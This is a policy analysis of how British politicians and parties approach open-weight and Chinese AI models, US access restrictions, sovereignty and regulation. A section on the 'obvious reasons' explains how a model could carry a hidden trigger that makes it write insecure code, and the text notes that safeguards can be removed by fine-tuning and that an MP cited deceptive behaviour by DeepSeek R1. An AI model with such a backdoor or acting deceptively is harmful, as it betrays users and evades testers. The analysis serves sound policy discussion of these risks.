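On 11 February 2025, the Conservative peer Lord Patten asked the government how it assessed the risk that someone would use low-cost open source AI to attack British security. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its cheap and capable R1 model three weeks earlier. Lord Patten did not mention China, and an attacker can misuse an American model as easily as a Chinese one.

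Lord Vallance, then the science minister, replied that a team called the Central AI Risk Function kept a register of AI risks and that AISI evaluated both open and closed models. He said the government would weigh the dangers of open source against its benefits for transparency and safety research. He did not say how serious the government thought the risk was.

In December 2025 an MP asked what the spread of Chinese open source AI platforms might mean for Britain. Narayan answered that open-sourcing a model "decentralises control", which lets more developers experiment but also lets malicious users remove safeguards, a point that applies to open models from any country. He came closest to discussing China when he advised people to consider whether they trusted the organisation hosting a model and handling their queries. He left that choice to consumers and businesses, and added that AISI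 tested models "wherever they come from".

Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, wants Britain to train its own models. According to Westminster Brief's transcript, he told the Lords on 16 June 2026 that access to American models would be restricted again, and that Britain should not rely on Chinese open source models either, "for obvious reasons". He did not give the reasons, and the minister who replied did not mention China.

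### What the "obvious reasons" might be

There are at least four possible worries about a Chinese model, and running it on a British machine deals with only one of them.

That worry is about where data goes. Someone who uses DeepSeek's own app sends questions to servers in China, whereas a hospital that runs the downloaded weights on its own computers does not. Narayan's advice about hosts helps with this. A careful hospital would also limit the model's internet access, because an AI agent that can browse and send messages could leak data from any machine.

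Chinese developers train their models to avoid or slant certain subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. This censorship is in the weights, so a downloaded copy behaves the same way. That would matter to a school or an embassy, though hardly to a company sorting invoices. Users who know what to look for can remove some of the censorship by fine-tuning the model.

Hidden flaws are harder to deal with. A developer could in principle train a model to work normally until it meets a particular phrase, and then to write insecure code. Publishing the weights would not reveal the flaw, because nobody can reliably work out a model's behaviour by reading billions of numbers. Examiners can test a downloaded model as often as they like, but they could still miss the flaw if they never tried the phrase. An American developer could do the same, but people who worry more about Chinese models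 usually have in mind the Chinese state's power over the companies that make them.

Finally, a Chinese company could stop publishing new versions of its model, perhaps on its government's orders, and a British firm that had built its products on the model would gradually fall behind its competitors. That would harm the firm, but much more slowly than losing access to an online service overnight.

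### The American limits of 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A peer told the Lords on 16 June that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably tell which of its users were American, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The administration then limited OpenAI's latest models to a small group of approved American companies and organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*. By early July the administration had partly lifted the restrictions on Anthropic.

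Peers disagreed about what had happened. The peer who mentioned the 90 minutes said the White House had gone from no regulation at all to "100% control". Another understood that the Americans had acted because of security flaws and saw no hidden agenda. A third pointed out that Anthropic had released the models even though AISI had already found ways round their safeguards, and wanted the institute to have a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister repeated the government's preference for regulation by sector.

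Anthropic withdrew the models in June on Washington's orders, which would have been impossible if it had published the weights. Closed models are safer in that a developer can withdraw one with a dangerous flaw, but they are less dependable because users can also lose access when a government orders it.

The next interruption affected Britain's testers. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, "because they're American companies". Anthropic then restricted access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

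The administration had changed its mind by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters summarised in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) drew on the same story and credited the reversal to lobbying by Narayan. Narayan made his statement to MPs about retaining the institute's access the next day.

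The September dispute does little to strengthen the case for open models. AISI needs to examine dangerous models before release, and it depends on the developer for that even if the weights will later be public.

### How far a downloaded model protects Britain

Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, suggested in a debate on 10 March 2026 that sovereign technology should mean technology that a foreign power could not switch off (Parallel Parliament (2026)). A foreign power could not switch off a downloaded model, but it might be able to switch off the computers that run it.

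Researchers from the University of Oxford briefed parliamentarians in July on Britain's dependence on foreign-controlled computing. Britain hosts about 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control of only about 0.1 per cent, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Amro Awad, one of the researchers, said foreign cloud companies operated most of the rest of the capacity in Britain through a "control plane", the software that manages the machines. If those companies or their governments restricted access, the servers could become unusable.

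A hospital that ran a downloaded model on an American company's cloud could lose the cloud service it needed to run the model, even though it still had the file. Running the model on its own machines would be safer, though the hospital would eventually need new chips. Dame Chi Onwurah, who had secured the March debate, warned that the United States could restrict the supply of advanced chips, and could put British companies on an export blacklist that would cut them off from cloud services and software.

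Small models give Britain the most independence. The largest models come closest to replacing the American services, but they need specialised chips that Britain mostly does not control.

Some businesses seem to be moving towards local models. James Drayson, who runs the AI company Locai Labs, said in a report by the industry body OpenUK that recent policy had turned a hypothetical worry about control into "a reality and a precedent". His company might well benefit from such a move. Computer Weekly's *OpenUK calls for a UK version of the Linux Foundation* says the same report named Kimi K3 as an open-weight rival to the American frontier models. Kimi comes from a Chinese company, Moonshot AI, so a British firm that wants to depend less on the United States may end up depending on China.

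### Onwurah's exchange with Narayan

Ministers hoped that having something other countries need would give Britain the leverage to protect its access to foreign technology. In the March debate, Narayan defined technology sovereignty as having enough "strategic leverage" over a technology to be sure of continued access to its critical inputs. He described three steps: obtaining enough inputs such as chips, buying them from a wider range of suppliers, and building the most critical things in Britain.

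In this debate, Onwurah called herself "a huge advocate for open source" and said that all the AI models then being deployed in the public sector were proprietary. She asked whether Narayan's department required open source when it approved large IT purchases, but he did not answer that question.

She later interrupted him to ask whether a large language model was a critical input and whether it needed to be British. Narayan said it was uncertain whether all the capability would end up in closed models or whether "open-source, open-weight models might be part of it". He then called "it" a "pretty important part of the stack", where "it" could mean language models in general or open ones. He said Britain might need to develop some ability of its own in small models or in distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. He did not say whether Chinese open models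 would be acceptable or whether anyone should restrict them.

The letters that followed did not discuss the subject further. Onwurah (2026) wrote to Narayan on 31 March with the questions she thought he had not answered. One heading began with "Open Source", but the questions under it were about open standards, the government's cloud strategy, its reliance on foreign cloud companies and guidance on buying sovereign AI. Open standards help different products work together, and a closed model can comply with them.

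Narayan (2026) replied on 15 April without mentioning open models. He planned no new central reporting on open standards, but said a team in the Government Digital Service was collecting data on where public services depended on particular types of supplier. He wanted those services to keep "access to the frontier and to global technology markets". He also listed China among the countries whose partnerships with Britain remained central. The correspondence is good evidence of Onwurah's concern about American technology companies, but not of either politician's view on restricting open weights.

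### The July committee report

The American order came two months after Narayan's letter, and the government did not change its approach. The minister who answered peers on 16 June said Britain should offer "technologies that no one else can live without". She said the government's investment in sovereign AI was £1.6 billion, including £1.1 billion for a plan to support AI hardware.

Onwurah's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was not persuaded. Its *Science diplomacy* (2026), published on 7 July, used the American restrictions to show how precarious Britain's position was. Onwurah said leverage might not be enough and that without a realistic plan Britain could lose access "at the whim of its partners".

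Leverage seems unlikely to have helped in June. The Trump administration's order cut off American companies' access too, so a threat to restrict British chip exports might not have stopped it. Leverage could be more useful in slower disputes, such as the one over AISI's testing, where there was time to negotiate.

The committee also criticised the government for not saying which technologies Britain should own. The Conservatives had used a framework called "own-collaborate-access", but Labour had not referred to it in any publication, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). Keir Starmer, then the outgoing prime minister, had argued that a public list of technologies in need of investment would reveal Britain's weaknesses to hostile countries. The committee thought this secrecy probably hid nothing from Russia or China but left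 British technology companies uninformed. It suggested that ministers could share sensitive details with Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee.

The report covered space and quantum technology as well as AI. Neither Computer Weekly nor Times Higher Education mentioned any recommendation on open models. An MP could agree with all the criticisms the two outlets described and still want the country to rely on closed models, as long as Britain owned them.

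By November, the think tank IPPR considered it a "realistic possibility" that Britain would lose access to critical systems. IPPR's *Locked in* also noted that governments were investing billions in sovereignty without a clear idea of how much control they could achieve.

### A British model

Tarassenko proposes training a model in Britain. He told the Lords in June that the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, could lead a team to do this for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars", using data from organisations such as the BBC and the Met Office. He declared an interest as a senior adviser to the institute. The minister promised to raise the proposal with her department and write to him. In October the institute's chief, George Williamson, also argued that Britain needed AI that nobody abroad could cut off (Stan (2026), in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched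 off*).

Tarassenko's price seems plausible for a useful model but not for a leading one, judging by the training costs that Epoch estimated for the Lords inquiry. A British model might therefore summarise medical notes well but be a poor substitute for Mythos in finding software flaws.

In June the British firm Cosine recruited BT, HSBC, BAE and others to help build a sovereign AI model, Lumen Sovereign, on Isambard-AI (Constantin (2026), in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*). The government's sovereign AI fund has invested in Cosine. The fund has also backed chip companies, including Fractile in November, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026).

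A sovereign model need not be open. Tarassenko promised that his would follow British values, including transparency, but he did not say the institute would publish the weights, and his earlier plan for NHS models would have kept them closed. Britain could lose control of a closed model if a foreign company bought its developer. Onwurah reminded MPs that DeepMind was founded in Britain before Google bought it. If a British developer had already published its weights, they would remain available after a sale.

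The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued in *The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) that Britain could not match the scale and capital of the United States or China at the frontier and did not have to. It proposed a national open source AI laboratory instead. The government took a step in that direction in June, when it offered Oxford and University College London up to £60 million to develop cheaper open source AI for businesses and public services (Young, 2026, *Oxford and UCL to lead £60m drive to make AI cheaper*).

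These projects do not yet amount to a plan. Daws (2026) reported in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* that in October the council urged the government to write a plan and warned that Britain could otherwise become merely a valuable customer for other countries' AI.

### An alliance of middle powers

The Oxford researchers thought no medium-sized country was likely to reach the frontier alone. They proposed a consortium with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, modelled on Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN. In the March debate, the Labour MPs Anneliese Dodds and Gordon McKee also called for cooperation with Europe, and Narayan expressed "total affirmation" of working with like-minded countries.

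A consortium could give every member government a copy of the weights without publishing them. No member could then cut off the others, and the public could not download the model and misuse it. This might appeal to politicians who fear both foreign control and open release. It would do less for start-ups, which would need permission to use the model. The weights would also be easier to steal because they would be stored in more places. The members would have to agree on who paid and what the model was for, which could take years.

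### Foreign open models with checks

Using existing open models would be faster and cheaper than building new ones. Ukraine based its national language model on Gemma, an open-weight model from Google. A Ukrainian contributor to a Tony Blair Institute report said that sovereignty meant "owning the adaptation layer", the part a country adds to suit its own needs.

British supporters of this approach include researchers at the University of Cambridge (2025), who recommended linking open model development to public computing and encouraging institutions to adopt the results. OpenUK told Conservative technology spokespeople in March that open source could at least partly solve the problem of depending on a few foreign companies (Lwin 2026, *OpenUK Meeting with the DSIT Opposition Team*).

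A public body could reduce the risks by testing a model on the work it is meant to do, restricting its internet access and keeping a second model ready. AISI's tests would help with some dangers, but a test of whether a model can assist a criminal might not reveal a flaw hidden by its developer.

This approach depends on foreign companies continuing to publish good models. An international limit on the most capable open weights would protect Britain from some kinds of misuse, but would also leave it with weaker alternatives if the US government cut off access to closed American models. If only Western developers obeyed the limit, the best remaining open models would be Chinese. Ministers who want both strict limits and independence from the United States would need a British or allied alternative to American models.

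### Limits on what the government uses

The government can also keep certain models out of its own systems. On 24 November 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether the Foreign Office used any open-weight model from a Chinese developer. Uma Kumaran replied on 2 December that the department did not make such models "available to staff on our cloud platforms" (UK Parliament's *China* (2026)).

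Her answer was narrower than his question. It did not cover models on individual computers or products that suppliers had built on Chinese weights. She also did not say whether the department had banned Chinese models or had just never offered them. The answer is useful evidence because it concerns open-weight models, but it describes only one department's practice, and she gave no reason for it.

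The United States has gone much further. In October it told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products developed using DeepSeek, from their systems, according to SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). Its reasons included DeepSeek's servers in China and the possibility that China would obtain sensitive data (Chan (2026), *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*).

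Those reasons apply to DeepSeek's online service. They are much weaker reasons for banning an American company's product that runs a downloaded DeepSeek model on American machines. That ban makes more sense as a precaution against hidden flaws. Britain would struggle to enforce a similar rule, because a department may not know which model is inside the software it buys, and a supplier can fine-tune a Chinese model and rename it.

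Julia Lopez, the Conservative technology spokesperson, oversaw the removal of high-risk Chinese suppliers from the core of Britain's 5G network when she was a minister. In March she told MPs that an earlier failure to scrutinise those suppliers had damaged both the economy and security. Speaking about technology in general, she said she did not think dependence on China and on America were "equivalent risks", but that sensible allies hedge.

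Replacing a language model should usually be easier than replacing network equipment, though a department would have to test its systems again. It is therefore less urgent to ban Chinese models before anyone has found a flaw in them. A purchasing limit also would not stop the attackers Lord Patten asked about.

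## Where the parties stand

British parties differ over how to regulate AI in general, but their front benches have said too little about open-weight models to show whether they differ on those too. Nobody mentioned open models in the two debates, one in each House, that best show how the parties compare.

| Party | Open models | AI rules in general |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Ministers support them but worry about the most powerful | Regulate most AI at the point of use |
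| Conservative | Ministers took a similar view until 2024; no clear position since | Rely on existing regulators and avoid the EU's approach |
| Liberal Democrat | A spokesman called them a route to sovereignty | Pass an AI bill and set up an AI safety agency |
| Plaid Cymru | Too little evidence | One MP wants a global prohibition on superintelligence |
| Green | Too little evidence | Careful regulation, as of 2024 |
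| SNP | Too little evidence | Too little evidence |
| Reform UK | No known statement | No known policy on AI models |

### Front-bench remarks on open models

Lord Clement-Jones, who speaks for the Liberal Democrats on technology in the Lords, has made the clearest statement from an opposition party. In September 2025 he asked whether open source AI was "a more straightforward path to AI sovereignty", according to Parallel Parliament's *Open Artificial Intelligence Service* (2025). He argued that Britain could use its own expertise to build on open models without investing huge sums in training, and he wanted the government's Sovereign AI Unit to support this. Lord Vallance, then the science minister, agreed that openness was important but said Britain also needed partnerships to access existing models, as well as its own hardware, data and skills.

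Clement-Jones's plan works only while somebody else pays to train good models and publishes them. He did not say whether any model would be too dangerous to publish. By June 2026 he was calling for binding AI regulation, so he evidently thought open models and regulation were compatible.

Most of the Conservative record dates from the party's time in government, when Michelle Donelan and Viscount Camrose welcomed open models but worried about the most powerful ones. Baroness Stowell later argued for open source as a backbencher. In November 2026, Ben Spencer asked about Chinese open-weight models in the Foreign Office, which shows concern about a supplier but not whether he would limit publication.

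Labour ministers have voiced the most enthusiasm for open source AI. In June 2026, Kanishka Narayan told open source developers, "If you're building in the UK, we want to back you," according to The AI Summit London. He was much less positive about open-weight models that October.

### MPs debate AI safety, December 2025

On 10 December 2025 MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, where debates do not end in votes. The transcript from Parallel Parliament (2025) shows that Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, had help from PauseAI. He wanted an AI bill and perhaps an AI select committee. He cited DeepSeek's R1 as one example of deceptive behaviour but did not mention that it was an open-weight model.

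Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives, accused Labour of repeatedly delaying the binding rules promised in its manifesto, and said the uncertainty was harming business confidence and investment. He did not ask for those rules. He warned against the EU's approach and thought it "naive at best" to expect hostile states to follow international protocols on AI. He supported quick action on specific harms, such as chatbots that encourage suicide and AI-made child abuse images. His support for such action fits well with bans on models made for one criminal purpose, but reveals little about his view of a capability threshold.

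Victoria Collins, for the Liberal Democrats, wanted an AI bill, a digital bill of rights and an AI safety agency that could have its headquarters in Britain. She said businesses would not spend money on technology they could not trust. When the Labour MP Sarah Russell asked her whether Britain should look hard at the EU's rules and consider aligning with them, she replied, "Absolutely." Alignment would matter for open models because the EU's rules on general-purpose AI cover them.

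Her Liberal Democrat colleague Martin Wrigley questioned whether anyone could regulate a technology. He compared it to regulating the wheel rather than the car, and wanted rules on how people used AI. Taken literally, his position would leave the publication of weights unregulated. Narayan, replying for the government, agreed with his distinction between a technology and its uses, so on this point Wrigley was closer to the Labour minister than to his own front bench.

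Seven Labour backbenchers spoke, and most focused on existing harms, including deepfakes, bias against women and the copying of novelists' work. Only Anneliese Dodds asked for compulsory evaluations of frontier models in advance. Neil Duncan-Jordan objected to a handful of companies deciding humanity's future "behind closed doors". Supporters of open models often make the same complaint, but his remedy was international agreement.

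Mark Sewards was the most supportive of experimentation. He had launched a chatbot version of himself for constituents and found that tighter limits made it safer but much less useful. He wanted businesses to have room to try things, along with "proportionate regulation".

Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru took the strictest position of any party politician there. He called for a "safety-first approach" and a worldwide ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely. He thought the ban would work only if the United States and China joined. Jim Shannon of the Democratic Unionist Party wanted to balance the benefits and risks, and admitted that he knew very little about the technology.

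### Six Conservative peers, June 2026

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, secured a short Lords debate on 4 June 2026 about whether Britain needed a cross-sector AI bill. Six Conservatives spoke, and they agreed on very little (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Holmes wanted Parliament to put a set of principles into law. Lord Black of Brentwood, deputy chairman of the Telegraph's owner, also thought legislation was overdue, mainly to protect publishers and restrain large technology companies. Baroness Harding still preferred a commission, followed by the government's usual consultation papers. She opposed both hurried legislation and banning the technology.

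Lord Harper rejected a single AI regulator but supported a "relatively short piece of legislation" requiring existing regulators to adopt common principles. He and Holmes disagreed mainly about how much the law should do. That difference could matter a great deal for open models, because Harper's law would keep regulation at the point of use, which leaves a gap around publishers of weights, whereas Holmes wanted duties on developers themselves.

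Lord Young of Acton opposed new domestic rules. He feared that red tape would favour "well-resourced incumbents" over small newcomers, which is also a common argument against restricting open models. He proposed negotiating an international framework with the United States, based on the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Such a framework would probably make limits on publication harder to justify, though he did not discuss model weights.

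Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservative front bench, thought one regulator could not cover health, defence, education and every other sector. But he also wanted controls to stop people from getting dangerous knowledge about biological weapons from AI. Sector regulators could hardly impose those controls on a downloaded model.

Labour peers put more pressure on their own minister. Baroness Alexander asked whether the government would regulate AI at the point of development and require tests before release. Lord Watson, a ControlAI supporter, noted that Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from the public because of its dangerous abilities, and warned that a company more concerned with profit might not do the same. Young, by contrast, thought Anthropic's referral of Mythos to AISI showed that companies had a commercial reason to take safety seriously. One company's care with a closed model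 is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially for developers that publish their weights.

Harper asked Baroness Lloyd, the minister, why Labour had dropped its promise to legislate. She answered that AI had many applications and that regulators understood their own sectors. Those are reasons for the current policy, but both were equally true when Labour made the promise, so they don't explain why Labour dropped it.

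### What the Holmes bill would require

Holmes had already drafted the kind of law he wanted as a private member's bill, which reached its third reading in the Lords in May 2024 but never got to the Commons, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2023). He introduced it again on 4 March 2025. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists only a first reading, which is a formality, in the session that followed.

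The 2023 text, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2024* (2023), would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them. The authority is not quite the single regulator that Harper opposed. The 2025 version kept it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2025 including establishment of AI Authority* (2025).

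Ministers would also have to make regulations that impose four main duties:

- Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI must appoint an AI officer responsible for its safe and unbiased use.
- Anyone involved in training AI must give the authority a record of all third-party data and intellectual property used, and assure it that they had consent and complied with copyright.
- Anyone supplying a product or service that involves AI must give customers warnings and labels, and a chance to refuse consent.
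- Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI must let accredited auditors examine its systems.

The bill has no clause on open models. It neither exempts them nor restricts their publication, and it would give the authority no specific power to block a release. Its closest provision on openness is a principle that AI should generate data that others can find and reuse, but this does not cover model weights.

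Its general duties would still affect open models. A doctoral student who fine-tuned a downloaded model would probably count as training AI and have to report the data used. The student could report the new examples, but would seldom know what data the original developer had used. If the regulations treated the downloaded weights as third-party intellectual property, the student might have to vouch for them too.

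The duty to warn customers would be hard to apply to a developer that gives its model away. The developer could put warnings in the documentation, but could not make sure that people using somebody else's product built on the model saw them. For a British developer that trained a strong model on text from the web, the largest obstacle might be proving that the text's owners consented. The bill would let ministers accept implied consent, under which owners have to opt out, and that would make the duty to prove consent much lighter.

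The effect on small firms would depend on how ministers wrote the regulations. If ministers applied the bill's wording literally, a café that used a chatbot to answer emails would need an AI officer. But under the bill, burdens should be proportionate to benefits and set with Britain's competitiveness in mind, so ministers could presumably make the role very small.

#### Can regulation and innovation go together?

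Holmes told a conference in May 2025 that having to choose between regulation and innovation was "complete nonsense" (Hogg, 2025, *‘Complete nonsense’ to choose between AI innovation and regulation*). He said "right-size" regulation was good for innovators, investors, citizens and consumers. In the June 2026 debate he cited telecoms regulation, which he said had helped that industry grow.

Other speakers offered some support. Black said that after the competition regulator imposed rules on Google, the company gave publishers more control over their work and stayed in Britain. Dame Chi Onwurah, who once worked for the communications regulator, told MPs in December that governments had left the internet alone to encourage innovation and large companies had since taken over most of it.

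These examples show that some rules can help innovation, but not that Holmes's rules would. His claim about "right-size" rules is hard to test, because he could say that any rule that hurt innovation was the wrong size. Lloyd also said that regulation and growth were not a trade-off, while declining to support his bill. She had in mind powers to let businesses test new products under relaxed rules.

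The claim is most plausible for duties that leave a model available. A start-up may well benefit if developers have to document their open models, because it can choose between them more easily. A rule against publishing a model would deprive the start-up of that model, even if safety justified the rule. Holmes's bill avoids this problem because it contains no such rule.

### Since Burnham took over

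Both debates took place before Keir Starmer resigned on 22 June 2026 (Chatham House, *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy*, 2026). Under Andy Burnham, Labour ministers have differed in tone. In September Louise Haigh was preparing to urge governments to heed experts' concerns, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Dismisses AI Doomsday Warnings as a Hoax* (2026). Two weeks later Narayan complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and wanted a middle way between that and "boomerism" (PoliticsHome, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026).

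Burnham sounded closer to Haigh. On 30 November he read MPs a letter in which AISI said that companies were using AI to build their next models. He called the day "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to Byrne's transcript. Within a week Jonathan Reynolds was arguing against a British law on frontier AI. Burnham wanted an international agreement, so the two positions are compatible, but a listener could easily have taken them for different policies.

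The government has been firmer with its own side than these differences suggest. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Alex Sobel's superintelligence ban, but the government again refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

There is much less evidence of the opposition front benches' views since July. Spencer's question is the main evidence on open weights, and statements from the months before July are still the best guide to their wider approach. In May Julia Lopez asked the government to guarantee that Britain would not align with EU technology rules, including the AI Act (Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026)). Her predecessor Alan Mak had also opposed over-regulation, though he was writing about technology in general.

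### Reform UK, the Greens and the SNP

No Reform UK, Green or SNP politician spoke in either debate. The SNP does not take seats in the Lords, so its absence from the June debate does not indicate its position.

Reform's 2024 manifesto did not explicitly mention AI, according to Civil Service College's *Special Election Webinar*. The party has since promised to scrap the Online Safety Act, which it calls an attack on free speech, although its leader, Nigel Farage, admitted that the party had no "perfect answer" for what should replace it (The Independent's *Reform pledges to scrap Online Safety Act over free speech concerns*). The act regulates online services, not the release of models. Reform might also oppose limits on publishing weights, but it might equally want to keep Chinese models out, and no known statement from the party makes its position clear.

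The same webinar grouped the Greens with Labour and the Liberal Democrats in 2024 as supporters of careful regulation, especially of frontier AI. The Loop's *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for* found that the Greens were mainly concerned with AI's effect on working life. Neither source covers the party's view of open models, and both summarise an election campaign, so they are a poor guide to its current views. The SNP's position is even harder to judge.

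### Does party predict attitude?

Party partly predicts front-bench views on AI in general. The Liberal Democrats' 2024 manifesto supported a cross-sector framework for AI and proposed citizens' assemblies on how the technology should be used, according to Autonomy's *Manifesto Review*. Collins and Clement-Jones still wanted legislation in 2025 and 2026. Conservative spokespeople in both Houses preferred to rely on existing regulators or warned against copying the EU. The parties differ most clearly over Europe, where Collins is open to aligning with the EU and Lopez is against it.

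Party is a much weaker guide to individuals' views. Holmes and Young, both Conservatives, are further apart than Markham and Lloyd, who spoke for opposing front benches but both wanted sector regulators to do most of the regulating. Among the Liberal Democrats, Wrigley is sceptical about regulating technology, while Lord Strasburger supports a moratorium. ControlAI, which lobbies politicians of every party, also has the impression that party matters little.

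Being in government may matter more than party. Labour promised binding rules in opposition, but its ministers now defend voluntary testing much as Conservative ministers did. Unlike backbenchers who call for a law, ministers would have to write it and answer for lost investment and for relations with Washington. But being in government doesn't explain every position. Alexander told peers in June that Rishi Sunak, nearly two years after leaving Downing Street, was still advising Britain not to move first.

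The speakers are also a skewed sample. MPs and peers who attend a debate on AI safety are probably more worried about AI than their colleagues. Most of the evidence of a Conservative split comes from the Lords, whose members do not face voters. Spencer was the only Conservative to speak in the December debate, so the debate is not evidence of what the party's backbench MPs think.

Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat front-benchers have all spoken broadly in favour of open models. This apparent agreement rests on remarks by only a handful of people, none of whom had to vote on a specific limit.

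## Whether one country can restrict a model that anyone can download

A politician could accept that some open-weight models are too dangerous to publish and still doubt that Britain can do anything about it alone. Nearly all the leading developers are abroad, and people in Britain can download their models from an American website. Supporters of limits reply that a law can prevent some harm even if it doesn't stop everyone.

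### Reynolds's two claims

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argued in a BBC interview on 6 December 2026 that no single country could legislate for the most advanced AI models by itself, though none of his reported remarks was about open-weight models. He said that the most advanced models come first from the United States and later from China, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, and that a country that tried to legislate alone might find it had "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reported that he also thought having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Officials also feared that setting up a new regulator could make AISI lose its early access to American systems.

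He was making two claims: that a British law would not work, and that it would make Britain lose access to the best models. For a closed model, the second claim is much stronger. A company that sells access to British banks and hospitals has contracts, revenue and usually staff in the country. If Parliament required the company to submit its models for testing, it would have to obey or leave. The law would have an effect either way, but if the company left, its British customers would lose the model. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, relied on this leverage when he replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

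For open models, the stronger objection to a law is that it would not work. People in Britain can download Kimi K3 even if its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, has no British customers, so the company could ignore a British law and lose little. But it also could not punish Britain by taking the model away, and AISI would have little early access to lose because its agreements are mostly with Western companies.

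### How often companies hold models back

The best evidence on lost access is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It records whether each release reached Britain and the EU later than the United States, or not at all, and gives the most likely reason, judged from public sources.

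Companies had delayed or withheld about 26 of the releases (7 per cent) in Britain and about 41 (11 per cent) in the EU. The researchers examined the causes of 68 cases, roughly the sum of those two figures, so they apparently counted a release twice if it was affected in both places. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 to regulation, mainly data protection law and especially the rules on training with personal data.

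The study supports Reynolds in one respect, because it suggests that companies hold models back when they are unsure about the law. But it does not measure how they would react to a duty to test models before release. Britain had no such duty, and the EU could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The study found no strong evidence that the act had delayed anything.

The delays also rarely affected the models Reynolds was worried about. Britain never had to wait for the top-ranked model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what models can do. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies' public releases was late in Britain or the EU. GovAI suggested that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier than European regulation, and Washington's order to Anthropic that June is an example. John Lidiard, one of the researchers,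 reached a much milder conclusion than Reynolds and asked policymakers to consider delays "as a factor" when they design rules, according to Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*.

GovAI's summary does not include separate figures for open-weight models or describe how the researchers treated them. The 375 releases very probably include some, because Meta published the weights of many of its models in those years. Meta had the highest rate of delayed and withheld releases, at about 15 per cent in Britain and 26 per cent in the EU, but these figures could reflect problems with its chatbots and other services. All four companies are American, so the study cannot show how Chinese developers would respond to a British law.

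In 2024 Meta said it would release a Llama model that could handle images and sound, but not in the EU, where it called the regulatory environment unpredictable. According to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*, European companies would also be unable to use the model, even though Meta was offering it under an open licence. Reynolds's worry about access therefore applies to open models to some extent, but only for people who obey licences.

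### From a foreign laboratory to a British hospital

Suppose a Chinese laboratory publishes a capable general-purpose model on Hugging Face. A ten-person company in Bristol downloads it, fine-tunes it on referral letters, and sells the product to a hospital, which uses it to sort patients by urgency. A criminal also downloads the model and removes its safeguards.

| Measure | What it would reach | What it would miss |
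|---|---|---|
| Release threshold | A laboratory with business in Britain; the Bristol company, if it publishes its own version | A laboratory with no British business; copies already downloaded |
| Testing duty | The Bristol company, if the duty covers products sold in Britain | The criminal's version |
| Hosting duty | British downloads from Hugging Face | Other websites; copies already downloaded |
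| Shutdown order | The hospital's product, if it runs in a British data centre | Copies on private computers or on servers abroad |
| Supplier rule | The Bristol company and perhaps the laboratory | Anyone who does not supply an essential service |

The release threshold would work best for a laboratory owned by a company like Meta, because ministers could fine its British business. Meta might respond by refusing to license the model to British users. The Bristol company would then lose its model, though the criminal could keep using it. A Chinese laboratory with no money or staff in Britain could ignore a fine.

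Parliament could instead forbid people in Britain from possessing any model above the threshold, as it has with models made to generate child abuse images. Such a ban would apply to the Bristol company, but also to every university researcher with a copy, which makes it far harsher than a limit on publication.

A threshold could also miss the version that the company uses. When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models distilled from it, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on who loses time when a developer keeps its weights closed. A firm of ten people would more likely build on one of these than on the full model, and so might a criminal. If ministers set the threshold by ability, the smaller models could fall below it.

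Examiners would need the laboratory's help to test its model before the weights are published, though they might get a short chance without it. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and let customers use it online that day, but published the weights only on 27 July. AISI could have spent those eleven days testing the model as an ordinary customer, but only with its safeguards on and without fine-tuning it as a criminal would. Other developers publish the weights on the day they announce a model, which leaves no time for such testing.

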